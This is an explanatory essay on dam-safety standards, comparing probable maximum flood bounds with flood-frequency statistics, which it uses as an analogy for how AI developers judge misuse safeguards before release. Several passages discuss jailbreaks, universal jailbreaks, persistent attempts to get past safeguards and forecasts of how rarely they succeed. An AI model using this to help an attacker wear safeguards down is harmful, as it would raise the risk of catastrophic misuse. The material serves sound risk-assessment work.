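# Worst-case bounds versus statistical extrapolation in AI deployment decisions

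## The decision and the two ways of making it

Worst-case bounds and statistical extrapolation are two ways of setting a safety standard against events so rare that records hold few or no examples of them. Dam engineers have used both for decades. A worst-case bound is an estimate of the most severe event that experts think possible, and engineers design for that event without saying how likely it is. Statistical extrapolation fits a probability distribution to measured floods or storms and uses it to estimate how large rarer ones would be. Companies that build advanced AI models face a similar decision when they judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release.

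For the dam designer, the decision is largely about the spillway, the channel that carries excess water past the dam. If more water arrives than the reservoir and spillway can handle, it runs over the top and may wash the dam away. Such overtopping accounts for about 34% of dam failures in the United States, according to *Extreme floods do occur*, a lesson written for dam owners and engineers. The country has more than 16,000 high-hazard dams, meaning dams whose failure would probably kill people, according to the National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024), a review that the US weather agency NOAA requested. The National Academies' *Extreme Floods and Earthquakes*, a chapter from the 1980s, describes the designer's problem as "how much protection should be provided for the dam", given a flood that can happen but may never come in the dam's lifetime.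 Engineers could in theory build spillways for five times the largest flood they think possible, but hardly anyone would pay for that, so the designer has to choose a limit.

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in an essay that the company had recently paused general release of its new frontier models, the most capable ones. It did so because its misuse classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's use for dangerous requests and answers, were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, which Nolan (2026) reported from the same essay in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, is a separate measure. Any standard of this sort has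 to specify how rare safeguard failures must be before a dangerous model may be released, and it cannot require that they never happen. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that nobody can bring the risks to precisely zero, but argues that the right choices can make them very small. That leaves open how small the risks must be and how a developer would know they are that small.

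This section concerns catastrophic misuse, mainly biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks severe enough to do comparable damage. A developer can learn about scam emails by counting complaints and fixing what went wrong. But for a weapon that could kill thousands, the standard exists to prevent even the first event, so the developer must decide whether to deploy with few or no past cases to count. In all of these cases a person does the damage with a model's help, which is a different problem from a model causing harm on its own initiative.

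### Worst-case bounds

The dam engineer's bound starts with the probable maximum precipitation (PMP), traditionally defined as the greatest depth of rainfall physically possible for a given place, storm area, duration and time of year. Meteorologists estimate it from a catalogue of the largest storms on record. Engineers then calculate the flood that such a storm would send into the reservoir, given the shape and condition of the land upstream. This is the probable maximum flood (PMF). Many US jurisdictions require high-hazard dams to be able to pass it.

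The National Academies found that probable maximum precipitation across the United States is between two and six times as deep as the 24-hour rainfall expected once in a hundred years at the same locations.

Despite the word "probable", neither PMP nor PMF comes with a probability. US nuclear regulation has long relied on the PMF for plants on rivers, and the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, acknowledges that conservative estimates of this type have no explicit probability. The National Academies chapter from the 1980s explains that, without one, an engineer cannot say how much extra protection a bigger spillway would provide if a bigger storm raises the PMF estimate. A bound also depends on the estimate behind it, and real storms have exceeded PMP values, which by definition should be impossible.

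By analogy, a worst-case bound for AI would be an estimate of the most harm that a capable and determined person could do with everything the model knows, with its safeguards bypassed. The developer would then design to that estimate. If the harm would be catastrophic, the developer would withhold the model, withhold its dangerous abilities, or require safeguards that the best attackers available for hire cannot break. The developer would not need to estimate how often such a person comes along.

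### Statistical extrapolation

The statistical method estimates how often floods of a given size occur. It uses the annual exceedance probability (AEP), which is the chance that a flood (or rainfall) of a given size is exceeded in any one year. The return period is one divided by the AEP, so a flood with an AEP of 1% is a 100-year flood. *Floods*, a US Geological Survey guide for general readers, gives the example of a river with a 1-in-100 chance each year of a peak flow of 15,000 cubic feet per second. The name "100-year flood" misleads many people. Two can occur in consecutive years, because a flood one year does not lower the chance of another the next.

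To get such figures, hydrologists fit a curve to the record of past peaks at a site. The USGS asks for at least ten years of data, and prefers more. For a dam, the most important part of the curve is its tail, the rare, extreme end. According to the 2024 National Academies review, historical rainfall records cover roughly 10 to 100 years, while storms of PMP size have return periods of roughly 10,000 to 10 million years. Estimates for events that rare therefore depend on the shape of the fitted curve and on whatever data the analyst can borrow from other sites. NOAA's published rainfall estimates stop at a return period of 1,000 years, though the National Academies report that some agencies and states have gone as far as an AEP of one in 10 million for dam safety.

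The same range of return periods shows that the two methods describe the same underlying risk. A PMP estimate has some chance of being exceeded even if no one states it, and on the review's rough figures that chance may differ a thousandfold between estimates. The committee recommended redefining PMP as a depth with an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded.

Even with perfect probabilities, someone would still have to make a policy choice about whether to plan for the thousand-year, the ten-thousand-year or the million-year flood. The US government made such a choice in the 1960s, when it based its flood insurance programme on the 1% flood. According to the USGS's *100-Year flood* (2010), it chose that level because it seemed a fair balance between protecting the public and regulating too strictly.

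AI researchers have begun to do something close to flood-frequency analysis. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, try to predict failures in large deployments from much smaller tests. In one example, they take 100 jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards) that all failed and forecast whether any of 100,000 more of the same kind would succeed. They can attempt this because a prompt that fails once may still have a small, measurable chance of working on another try. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies a similar idea to the riskiest query in a batch that the tester has not seen. Both papers use extreme value theory, the mathematics of how the largest values in a sample behave as the sample grows, which hydrologists also use for floods.

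### How small chances add up

A probability per year or per query means little until one knows the exposure, the number of chances there are for something to go wrong. Suppose an event has probability *p* on each occasion and there are *n* occasions. The chance that it does not happen on one occasion is 1 − *p*. If the occasions are independent, the chance that it never happens is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that it happens at least once is whatever remains:

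**1 − (1 − p)^n**

For a 100-year flood over 50 years, *p* is 0.01 and *n* is 50. The chance of no such flood is 0.99^50, or about 60.5%, which leaves a 39.5% chance of at least one. That risk is too high for a dam that should last a century. A 10,000-year flood has about a 1% chance of occurring in 100 years.

A dam with a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing each year has about a 1 percent chance of failing over a century, which may sound comfortable to the owner of one dam. A country's exposure is measured in dam-years, the number of dams multiplied by the number of years. If each of a government's 16,000 high-hazard dams had that annual chance of failing, the expected number of failures would be 1.6 a year, which the 2024 review rounds to roughly two.

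The arithmetic for AI is the same, with queries in place of years. If a model answers one million queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the expected number of harmful answers is one, and the chance of at least one is 63%. A tester who tried 1,000 of those queries before release would have about one chance in a thousand of seeing a harmful answer. This gap worried Jones and colleagues, who note that tests typically use hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed models answer billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-million failure rate means about a thousand failures daily.

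The formula assumes that every query has the same chance of producing a harmful answer, but the chances differ. Jones and colleagues therefore give each query its own probability and multiply together the chances that each one produces no harmful answer. Suppose that 999,999 queries in a million never produce a harmful answer and the last one always does. The average chance is still one in a million, but failure is certain if all million are asked, and anyone who finds that last query can use it again.

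The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but they can share a cause. One storm can strike several neighbouring dams, and a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many harmful requests, can defeat a safeguard for everyone who learns it. If the probability of failure on each occasion stays the same, a shared cause doesn't change the expected number of failures, but it makes them come in clusters.

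### Failures per query, per attempt and per year

"The safeguards fail one time in a thousand" could refer to at least three different quantities, and arguments about AI misuse go wrong when people switch between them.

Failures per query is the share of questions that draw a harmful answer. It is the easiest to measure, but it depends heavily on which questions are counted. Most ordinary traffic is homework and code, so a failure rate averaged over all traffic does not apply to people asking for nerve-agent recipes, and a rate measured on their requests does not apply to ordinary traffic.

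Failures per determined attempt is the share of serious efforts to cause harm in which the person gets the help they want. Such a person keeps trying after the first refusal. If each try at a dangerous question has a 1-in-1,000 chance of working, someone who makes 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of getting an answer, and after 5,000 tries the chance is above 99%. This calculation uses the exposure formula again and ignores anything the person learns along the way. But a weapon takes many steps, and one leaked answer may help very little. The failure rate per query can therefore be low while the rate per attempt is high, or the reverse, depending on how persistent people are and how much help they need.

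Catastrophes per year is the figure the public has reason to care about. It depends on how many people try, the failure rate per attempt, and uplift, the amount by which the model raises their chance of causing harm compared with the other tools they have. As an invented example, 100 people a year make a serious attempt, the safeguards fail for ten of them, and the model's help raises each of those ten people's chance of success by one percentage point. The expected number of additional catastrophes is then 100 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1 a year, which is one a decade. Halving any of the three inputs would halve that figure, though a developer has much control only over the failure rate and uplift.

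*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer might estimate the risk an AI assistant adds, starting from a test of how much time people need to find holes in its safeguards. The developer estimates the risk that already exists, then the risk the assistant would pose without safeguards, given how much time novices would need to cause harm and how many would be willing to spend it. The test results show how much more time the safeguards would require, and so how far they lower the risk. The developer then subtracts the existing risk from the risk with the safeguarded assistant. The result may be expressed in expected deaths per year, which, unlike a refusal rate, can be compared with other dangers. But it depends on a guess about how many people would persist, which can't be determined by testing the model.

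Dam engineers make similar distinctions. A 100-year storm does not always cause a 100-year flood, because dry soil absorbs water that would run off wet soil. A flood larger than the design flood may erode a dam slowly and breach only part of it. Each step has its own probability, so an estimate for one can't be used for the next.

Extrapolation tries to quantify each link in this chain and has the best data for the first, failures per query. A strict worst-case bound assumes that somebody gets through and covers only how bad the result could be.

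A developer can take one of three positions. It can design to the worst case and refuse to accept a catastrophic outcome just because its estimated probability is low. It can extrapolate from tests and release the model once the forecast failure rate falls below some tolerable level. Or it can combine the two, using fixed standards for the worst outcomes and probabilities where the data can support them. Dam engineers call a version of the combined approach risk-informed decision making. They decide from estimated probabilities and consequences together with engineering judgement and fixed standards. In the United States, *Selecting and Accommodating Inflow Design Floods for Dams* (2013), guidance from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), lets dam-safety authorities choose a design flood from either the estimated risks or a dam's hazard class. The profession has not settled which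 approach to use. In a survey of state and federal dam regulators that FEMA published in 2012, only 51% thought that the probable maximum precipitation and probable maximum flood were a reasonable design standard for high-hazard dams.

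## The case for designing dams to the largest possible flood

In March 1913, floods killed more than 600 people in Ohio, Indiana and nearby states and devastated the cities along Ohio's Miami River. The National Academies trace the probable maximum precipitation (PMP) to the work engineers did afterwards to protect the valley.

The Miami Conservancy District, which took on that job, needed to know how much rain could fall there. Its engineers collected records of extreme storms from around the country, published them as a catalogue in 1916, and worked out what such storms would do over the Miami River. They assumed that rainfall and floods have a natural limit. Robert Horton, the leading American hydrologist of the time, agreed, writing that a small stream could no more produce a major Mississippi flood than a barnyard hen could lay an egg a yard wide.

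Dam building sped up in the 1930s, and the US Army Corps of Engineers adopted the Ohio catalogue and extended it to other regions. In 1937 the US Weather Bureau set up a Hydrometeorology Section to work out how hard it could rain. In 1939, according to the National Academies' history of the method, the Bureau described its aim as finding the storm that no combination of weather conditions could exceed. Its meteorologists published their method in 1942 and 1944. In 1947 they issued the first general estimates, for the country east of the 105th meridian, which passes through Denver. By then government agencies and the engineering societies broadly agreed that dam designers needed a common standard.

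The Bureau called its figure the "maximum possible precipitation" until 1956, when it switched to "probable maximum". A 1960 Bureau paper explained that the old name suggested more certainty than the data allowed, but that the new name was not meant to change the values. Federal work on the estimates stopped in 1999, and some regions have had no update for more than 60 years.

### Why engineers wanted a bound

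The main technical argument for the method is that local rainfall records are too short to estimate very small probabilities. If a storm of a given size comes once every 10,000 years or once every million, a century of records will almost certainly not include one, so an engineer who finds none has learned almost nothing about which rate is correct.

A storm catalogue draws on a much larger area than a local gauge does. If a storm fell 300 miles away in similar country, it could probably have fallen here, and a designer who ignores it because the local gauge never recorded one like it takes a needless risk. Hydrologists call this trading space for time. In a 1964 handbook that the National Academies quote at length, the meteorologist Gilman added that the resulting estimates stay close to what has been observed, because they start from the largest recorded storms and keep their patterns.

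There is also a moral argument. People who live below a dam usually did not choose the risk, while the owner saves money by building a smaller spillway. The National Academies chapter from the 1980s gives fairness, not economics, as the usual reason for designing to the PMF. On this view, a dam should not add to the danger downstream if its builders can avoid it. The chapter also raises the worry that owners may make economic decisions about other people's lives without consulting them. A fixed worst-case standard does not leave that decision to the owner.

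Defenders can also point to a good record. The National Academies report that failures from floods larger than the design flood have been exceedingly rare in the United States. It is less clear how much the PMF contributed to this record, because many older dams have survived with spillways too small for it. The standard may be stricter than necessary, or most dams, whatever the size of their spillways, may never have faced a flood big enough to test them.

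Suppose 5,000 dams built to the full standard had each stood for 50 years, giving 250,000 dam-years. If their design floods had an AEP of one in 10,000, we would expect about 25 larger floods. We would expect 0.25 if the AEP were one in a million and 0.025 if it were one in 10 million. A record with no larger floods would be strong evidence against an AEP of one in 10,000, but would barely help distinguish one in a million from one in 10 million.

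### From a storm to a flood

Tarouilly and Tomlinson (2025), in *Probable Maximum Precipitation (PMP)*, call the usual procedure the storm-based method. Analysts take real extreme storms and increase their rainfall to a plausible maximum.

Much of the data in the storm catalogue used to estimate probable maximum precipitation (PMP) comes from bucket surveys, because the most extreme storms often miss the official gauges. Investigators visit the area afterwards and measure the water in containers that were left outside. They divide the volume of water by the area of the container's opening to get the depth of rain. For a record storm at D'Hanis, Texas, in 1935, the container was a cattle trough. Investigators tended to go where a flood had killed people or wrecked a railway, and where there was money for a survey, so the catalogue has too few storms from thinly populated areas. The National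 Academies infer from the federal record of river floods that many storms of PMP size are missing from the catalogue.

The analyst then decides which of the catalogued storms could have happened over the dam's catchment, the land that drains into its reservoir. The estimate is generally more sensitive to this step, called storm transposition, than to any other, and the step depends on a meteorologist's judgement about where a given kind of storm can occur. The Miami engineers made such a judgement in their original study when they left out a North Carolina storm of July 1916. It had dropped far more rain than anything else in their catalogue, but they thought such storms could not cross the mountains into Ohio.

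A catalogued storm may have had less moisture available than it could have had, and moisture maximization corrects for this. Rainfall depends on how much water vapour the air holds, how fast the air rises, how much of the condensed water reaches the ground, and how long the storm lasts. In the 1940s meteorologists had no way to measure the rising air inside a storm. They treated the rainfall itself as evidence of how strong the winds had been, and increased only the moisture:

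**maximized rainfall = observed rainfall × (maximum moisture ÷ moisture in the storm)**

In an invented example, a storm dropped 400 mm of rain when the air above it held 50 mm of water, and the local maximum for that time of year is 65 mm. The ratio is 65 ÷ 50, or 1.3, so the maximized rainfall is 400 × 1.3 = 520 mm. (A storm can drop far more water than the air holds at any moment because winds keep bringing in more.) Analysts cap the ratio at 1.5, though the National Academies found no clear justification for that number. If the air had held only 40 mm, the ratio would have been 1.625, and the cap would have cut the result from 650 mm to 600 mm.

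Both moisture figures are uncertain. Analysts usually lack direct measurements from inside a storm, so they infer its moisture from the dew point (the temperature at which air becomes saturated) at upwind weather stations. Different analysts may choose different stations. If an analyst estimated the storm's moisture at 45 mm instead of 50 mm, the answer in the example would rise from 520 mm to about 578 mm. Analysts often take the "maximum" moisture from a 100-year dew point, so it isn't a true maximum.

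Next the analyst moves the storm to the dam. If the maximum moisture there is 58.5 mm instead of 65 mm, the rainfall drops by a tenth, to 468 mm. Mountains make this step much harder because they force air upwards, which brings more rain on the windward side, and can keep moisture from reaching the far side. Many recent studies adjust for terrain with the ratio of the 100-year rainfalls at the two sites. If that rainfall is 220 mm at the dam and 200 mm where the storm fell, the factor is 1.1 and the estimate becomes about 515 mm. The National Academies found that nobody had rigorously tested this factor. The factor also reflects differences in moisture, so it may partly repeat the moisture adjustment.

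The analyst does this for every storm that could have reached the site, over a range of durations and areas. Traditionally, the last step was to draw a smooth curve over the largest results, which filled the gaps between storms. Recent state studies have mostly skipped the smoothing, which generally lowers the estimates and can make them change abruptly at the boundary between two zones.

Engineers then calculate the flood that the rain would produce. Over a catchment of 100 square kilometres, 515 mm of rain is 51.5 million cubic metres of water. If a fifth of it soaks into the ground, about 41 million cubic metres reach the reservoir. How fast the water arrives depends on the slopes, the soil, any snow on the ground and where the rain is heaviest. The resulting flood is the PMF. Calculating it also involves judgement, and the National Academies chapter from the 1980s warns that qualified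 experts working independently would not all arrive at the same flood.

To estimate the PMP, meteorologists maximize the moisture, hold the other factors to less extreme levels, and assume that at least one storm in the catalogue was about as efficient as a storm can be. They have never set every factor to its worst value. The Weather Bureau explained in its 1966 report on the Pacific Northwest that combining unlimited transposition with the highest values of wind, moisture and everything else would give unrealistic results. This answers critics who suspect that the PMP piles one extreme on another, but it also means that the PMP is the worst storm that meteorologists find reasonable, which is partly a judgement about likelihood. An AI developer who designs safeguards for the most capable *plausible* attacker makes the same kind of judgement.

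### The Smethport storm

On 18 and 19 July 1942, a storm near Smethport, Pennsylvania, dropped 780 mm of rain in four and a half hours, a world record for that duration. Fifteen people died in the flood, according to *Extreme floods do occur*. The area had no standard rain gauges, and the record figure comes from a mason jar. A survey supports the figure with more than 400 rainfall readings around the peak, and the river and debris flows were comparably extreme.

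It is harder to decide where else the storm could have happened. Federal meteorologists assumed it could have occurred anywhere in a region about 1,000 miles long, from northern Alabama to central New York, with a boundary near the western crest of the Appalachians. The National Academies call that boundary plausible but say nobody has given compelling scientific arguments for it. Over large parts of the eastern United States, the probable maximum precipitation for storms shorter than a day depends strongly on whether a site falls inside the region.

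Several newer state studies in the East put the PMP 20% to 60% below the federal figures, largely because they use narrower regions for Smethport and a few other storms. Two dam owners a few miles apart on either side of a state line could therefore pay very different amounts for a spillway, although the weather does not change abruptly at the border.

Estimates have also changed considerably elsewhere. Those for the eastern United States rose by 10% to 30% between 1947 and 1978. In a 1989 manual, the US Bureau of Reclamation, a federal dam builder, predicted that estimates for most of the country would change very little in the foreseeable future, because knowledge of severe storms had reached a plateau. A 2018 study for Colorado and New Mexico then lowered some estimates by as much as 62%. Some revision is normal in science, but estimates of a physical limit should not change by half when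 a different team calculates them.

### Whether a largest possible storm exists

In 1964, Gilman defended the idea of an upper limit on rainfall mostly by logic. He argued that one can surely name an amount of rain that could never fall, so there must be a smallest such amount, which is the true maximum. The argument is hard to fault, but it doesn't give engineers a usable design standard, because the limit could be far above anything a dam could survive. James Smith, a hydrologist who later chaired the National Academies' 2024 committee, accepted Gilman's conclusion in a 1993 handbook but wrote that finding the limit was the more troublesome problem.

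Horton worked on that problem until his death in 1945 and never produced a full theory. Such a theory would have to explain, among other things, how fast air can rise inside a storm, which is still unsolved. The National Academies concluded in 2024 that no theory built from basic physics establishes a limit or shows how large it would be.

Some hydrologists have looked for the limit in world records instead. They plot the greatest rainfall ever measured for each duration and draw a curve along the top of the points. A 1994 National Academies report gave one such curve, *R* = 16.4 × *D*^0.48, with rainfall in inches and duration in hours. For three days it gives about 3,250 mm. In February 2007 a storm on La Réunion, a mountainous island in the Indian Ocean, exceeded the curve by 500 mm to more than 1,000 mm over periods of three to six days.

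If a limit existed and storms came near it, the largest rainfall measurements should cluster just below it as records grow longer. Horton expected this, but later analyses have not found it. When statisticians fit extreme-value distributions to rainfall from around the world, the results mostly point to a tail with no upper limit. *A probabilistic approach to the concept of probable maximum precipitation* (Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis, 2006) tested moisture maximization with data from the Netherlands and found no evidence of an upper limit in either the moisture or the maximized rainfall. These results don't prove that rainfall is unlimited, since the records are short and the fits depend on assumptions, but they give engineers no limit to use.

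Some storms have also exceeded the official estimates. In September 1983, the heaviest six hours of rain over 100 square kilometres near Prescott, Arizona, reached 1.14 times the PMP for large-scale storms, and several small dams broke. In 2017, Hurricane Harvey's rainfall approached or exceeded some of the estimates for multi-day storms. A slightly different path could have brought much more rain, according to research that the National Academies cite.

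Manuel Benson, a hydrologist at the US Geological Survey, made the harshest version of this criticism in 1973. He argued that when meteorologists found they could not determine the maximum possible rainfall, they should have admitted failure and dropped the idea. Instead, he said, they kept it under a new name and it lost any clear meaning. He also objected on ethical grounds that the procedure led people to believe a design was almost free of risk. Official language gave this objection some support. The National Academies chapter from the 1980s quotes a federal description of the PMF as a flood with "virtually no chance of its being exceeded", and says that such statements may have kept alive "a myth of absolute safety".

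### The probability behind a PMP estimate

One attempt to find the AEP of a PMP value started from a shortcut that David Hershfield of the Weather Bureau published in 1961. Hershfield averaged the largest rainfall of each year at a gauge and added 15 times the standard deviation, which measures how much those yearly values vary. At a gauge with an average of 60 mm and a standard deviation of 20 mm, the PMP would be 60 + 15 × 20 = 360 mm. Fifteen was roughly the highest multiple that Hershfield found in a large set of station records.

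Koutsoyiannis (1999), in *A probabilistic view of Hershfield's method for estimating probable maximum precipitation*, reanalyzed the same data and found that they did not support a physical limit. Under the distribution Koutsoyiannis fitted, the multiplier of 15 has a return period of about 60,000 years. A dam designed for that storm has roughly a one in 600 chance of being hit by a larger one in a century. If all 16,000 high-hazard dams in the United States had a design storm with that return period, a larger storm would hit one of them about every four years on average.

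Estimated return periods for the storm-based method's PMP values vary widely. In 1994 the National Academies put them between 100,000 and a billion years for the US, as *Estimation of the probable maximum precipitation in Barcelona (Spain)* notes. By 2024 the National Academies had lowered the range to between 10,000 and 10 million years (annual exceedance probabilities of roughly 10^-4 to 10^-7).

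Whittier Narrows Dam in California is one of the few places with a detailed calculation of the annual exceedance probability (AEP) of the probable maximum precipitation (PMP). The mean estimate is about 4.7 × 10^-5, or once in 21,000 years, but the uncertainty spans a factor of nearly a thousand. The National Academies found that no one had comprehensively studied how to estimate the AEP of a PMP value, and they think the ordinary records of short, intense storms are too sparse to support such estimates.

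This weakens the fairness argument for the PMF, which is that requiring every high-hazard dam to pass it treats everyone downstream alike. If the true AEPs differ as much as these estimates suggest, some towns have far less protection than others, and nobody can say with confidence which ones.

### The PMP as a safety factor

Defenders can accept most of these criticisms and still keep the PMP. An engineer designs a bridge for twice its expected load because loads and materials are uncertain and experience shows that the margin works, not because a heavier load is impossible. The PMP may be the same kind of margin with a misleading name. The National Academies come close to this view when they call moisture maximization a plausible safety factor without a solid scientific foundation. Manuals from the World Meteorological Organization long included a similar definition, in which the PMP was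 whatever the standard steps produced, as long as competent experts judged it good enough for design.

Smith, the chair of the 2024 committee, said that assuming a limit was "the original sin and a brilliant engineering stroke" because it allowed very safe designs (Leslie, 2024, *Expert Panel Recommends Major Update for Key Rainfall Metric*). The 1994 National Academies committee had also found flaws in the estimates but saw no compelling case for immediate, widespread changes, partly because no alternative was clearly better.

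This seems a good defence of the decision to build dams this way in the 1940s, when the alternative was to extrapolate from even shorter records. It is a less persuasive reason to leave PMP estimates as they are, because a safety factor is most useful when engineers know roughly how large it is, and the margin in a PMP estimate varies with the place, the duration and the analyst.

The margin may also be smallest for dams with small catchments, where short, violent storms matter most. About half of US high-hazard dams have catchments smaller than 20 square kilometres. The method increases rainfall in proportion to moisture, but recent research suggests that one-hour extremes grow 1.5 to 2 times as fast as moisture does. If that held for the 30% increase in moisture in the earlier example, rainfall would rise by 45% to 60%, and the 400 mm storm would become 580 mm to 640 mm instead of 520 mm.

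Warming adds moisture to the air, but almost all US estimates of probable maximum precipitation (PMP) leave out this effect. When the National Academies reported in 2024, Colorado was the only state whose official PMP practice allowed for climate change. Two recent dam projects there added 7% to their PMP estimates to account for warming.

Engineers can keep using estimates of probable maximum precipitation (PMP) without claiming that nothing larger could happen. Australian guidance has assigned the PMP an annual exceedance probability since 1987 and treats the PMP as an amount a storm could conceivably exceed. The new definition the National Academies recommend for the United States would do something similar.

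### Failures in smaller floods

Even a perfect PMF estimate would protect a dam only against having too little capacity for floodwater. Most US dam failures have causes other than overtopping. Two recent cases show how those causes can operate in a flood well within the standard.

Oroville Dam in California is the tallest in the United States. On 7 February 2017 the concrete chute of its main spillway began to break up while carrying about 50,000 cubic feet of water per second, a fraction of its design capacity. The independent forensic team that reported in January 2018 concluded that water had got through cracks and joints in the concrete and lifted part of the slab from below. The flow then eroded the weak rock underneath. Operators reduced the releases to limit the damage, the lake rose, and water ran over the emergency spillway for the first time in the dam's history. The hillside below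 that spillway eroded so fast that officials ordered about 188,000 people to leave, though the main dam held. The forensic team traced the incident to weaknesses in the spillways' original design and construction that the owner, the regulators and the wider profession had failed to recognise for decades.

Edenville Dam in Michigan failed on 19 May 2020 in a flood well below its PMF. Its spillways could pass only about half of the PMF. Federal regulators had pressed the owner for years to enlarge them, and in 2018 they revoked the dam's hydropower licence, largely because the owner had not done so. But in the 2020 flood, the water never went over the top of the embankment. The forensic team concluded in its 2022 final report that a section of the earth embankment had collapsed through static liquefaction, in which loose, waterlogged sand suddenly loses its strength and flows like a liquid.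 The released water then destroyed Sanford Dam downstream.

Larger spillways might have kept the lake lower and prevented the collapse at Edenville, so the regulators had reason to demand them. But an inspector who checked only whether the spillways could pass the probable maximum flood would not have found the loose sand.

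## The case for return-period statistics

Statisticians object to the probable maximum flood (PMF) mainly because an owner who builds to this "maximum" still accepts some risk without knowing how much. A return period quantifies the risk, so engineers can compare it between dams, weigh it against the cost of reducing it, and check the estimate against later floods and revise it.

Suppose 500 people live below each of two dams and would all die if the dam overtopped. Neither dam can pass its PMF. The first can pass the 5,000-year flood and the second the 50,000-year flood. For the same money, an engineer could enlarge either spillway to pass a flood ten times rarer. The work would prevent an average of 9 deaths per century at the first dam and 0.9 at the second. A regulator who knew only that both dams fell short of the PMF could not tell which to fix first. In *Managing extremes in the Anthropocene*,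 Kaluarachchi and Alila similarly argue that flood management in general still concentrates on how large floods are, when reliable predictions of risk depend on how often they occur.

Checking the estimated probability of a rare event requires data from many sites. If 5,000 rain gauges run for 20 years, they collect 100,000 gauge-years of data, and rainfall should exceed the local 1,000-year estimate about 100 times. If it exceeded the estimates 300 times, they would probably be too low, even allowing for storms that hit several gauges at once. But the same gauges would record a million-year rainfall only 0.1 times on average, so this method cannot test estimates for the rarest events that dam designers care about.

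Hydrologists also expect to revise their estimates. The Interagency Advisory Committee on Water Data's *Guidelines for determining flood flow frequency* (1982) warned that an estimate may be out of date after a few years. The committee wanted analysts to review earlier estimates and explain any differences.

### Fitting a curve to past floods

Flood-frequency analysis usually starts with annual maxima, the highest flow in each year of the record. This discards some information, since the second-largest flood of a wet year may exceed the largest of a dry year, but floods from different years are more likely to be independent than floods from the same year.

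The analyst next chooses a family of curves. Suppose a river has *n* independent floods in a year, and each has a probability *F* of staying below some level. The chance that the largest of them stays below that level is *F* multiplied by itself *n* times. Koutsoyiannis (2003), in *On the Appropriateness of the Gumbel Distribution in Modelling Extreme Rainfall*, sets out the classical theory built on this. As *n* grows, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three forms, and many different kinds of flood lead to the same form. This is the extreme value theory that AI researchers have borrowed for language models. The generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution covers all three forms in one formula:

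**chance that the year's largest flood is below x = exp(−[1 + k(x − m)/s]^(−1/k))**

Here *m* is the location, which sets the general level of the yearly maxima. About 37% of years have a maximum below it. The scale, *s*, sets how much the maxima vary from year to year. The shape, *k*, controls the tail:

- If the shape is zero, the formula reduces to a simpler one called the Gumbel distribution. Making the return period ten times longer then adds about the same amount to the flood each time.
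- If the shape is positive, each tenfold step adds more than the one before, and the tail is "heavy".
- If the shape is negative, floods have an upper limit at *m* − *s*/*k*. A fitted curve can therefore represent a largest possible flood, if the data point to one. Koutsoyiannis considers this case of no practical interest in hydrology.

(Many hydrology texts reverse the sign of the shape.)

The analyst then looks for the location, scale and shape that best fit the record. Maximum likelihood picks the values that make the observed floods most probable. Another method uses L-moments, which are averages calculated from the ranked data.

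To find the flood with a return period of *T* years, the analyst sets the chance of staying below it to 1 − 1/*T* and solves for *x*. The answer is called the return level:

**x = m + (s/k) × [(−ln(1 − 1/T))^(−k) − 1]**

For a location of 100, a scale of 30 and a shape of 0.1, the 10-year flood is 176. The natural logarithm of 0.9 is −0.105, and 0.105 to the power −0.1 is 1.252. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 30/0.1, or 300, gives 76, which is then added to the location of 100.

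The last step is to compute a confidence interval, which shows how much the answer might have differed if chance had produced another record of the same length. A common method is the bootstrap, in which a computer draws many artificial records from the real data, fits the curve to each and measures how far the answers spread. Nielsen-Gammon (2020), in *Observation-Based Estimates of Present-Day and Future Climate Change Impacts on Heavy Rainfall*, used 1,000 such records to reproduce NOAA's intervals for Texas. The interval covers only the error from a limited sample, not model error, which here is the chance that the analyst chose the wrong family of curves or wrongly assumed a steady climate.

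The standard US method for river floods is Bulletin 17C, the USGS's *Guidelines for determining flood flow frequency*, which federal agencies should use in all their planning for water and related land. Instead of the GEV, it uses the log-Pearson Type III curve, which federal guidance has recommended since 1967. The analyst takes the logarithm of each year's peak flow and fits the curve using the mean, standard deviation and skew of those logarithms. The skew, like the GEV's shape parameter, strongly affects the tail of the curve and is hard to estimate from a short record.

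### The shape of the tail

The table gives the floods of a hypothetical river, in cubic metres per second, for three values of the shape parameter. The river's yearly maxima have a location parameter of 100 and a scale parameter of 30, in the same units.

| Return period | Shape 0 | Shape 0.1 | Shape 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 168 | 176 | 185 |
| 100 years | 238 | 275 | 326 |
| 1,000 years | 307 | 399 | 547 |
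| 10,000 years | 376 | 554 | 896 |
| 10 million years | 584 | 1,304 | 3,718 |

For the 10-year flood, the highest figure is about a tenth above the lowest. For the 10,000-year flood it is more than double the lowest, and for the 10-million-year flood it is more than six times the lowest. The National Academies give a range of 10,000 to 10 million years for the return period of PMP-size storms. Even an analyst with a full century of rainfall data must extrapolate a hundredfold to reach 10,000 years.

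These curves are hard to tell apart with a short record. According to Koutsoyiannis, if the true shape is zero, the variance of its L-moment estimate is 0.5633 divided by the number of years of data. With 50 years, the standard error is about 0.11, so a river with a shape of zero will quite often appear to have a shape of 0.1. An analyst would need about 225 years of data for 0.1 to be two standard errors from zero.

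Suppose the dam's designer assumes a shape of zero and builds a spillway for 376 cubic metres per second, expecting a larger flood once every 10,000 years. If the true shape is 0.1, a larger flood will occur about once every 680 years. If it is 0.2, one will occur about once every 190 years, and the chance of at least one in a century will be about 42% instead of 1%.

Something like this could have happened in Athens, which has the longest rainfall record in Greece. Koutsoyiannis analysed the wettest day of each year from 1860 to 1995. The full 136 years gave a shape of 0.185, and a statistical test clearly rejected the Gumbel distribution. But when he split the record into four 34-year periods, the test rejected it in only one. The data from the last period lay along the straight line that the Gumbel distribution predicts, and implied smaller extremes than the full record did.

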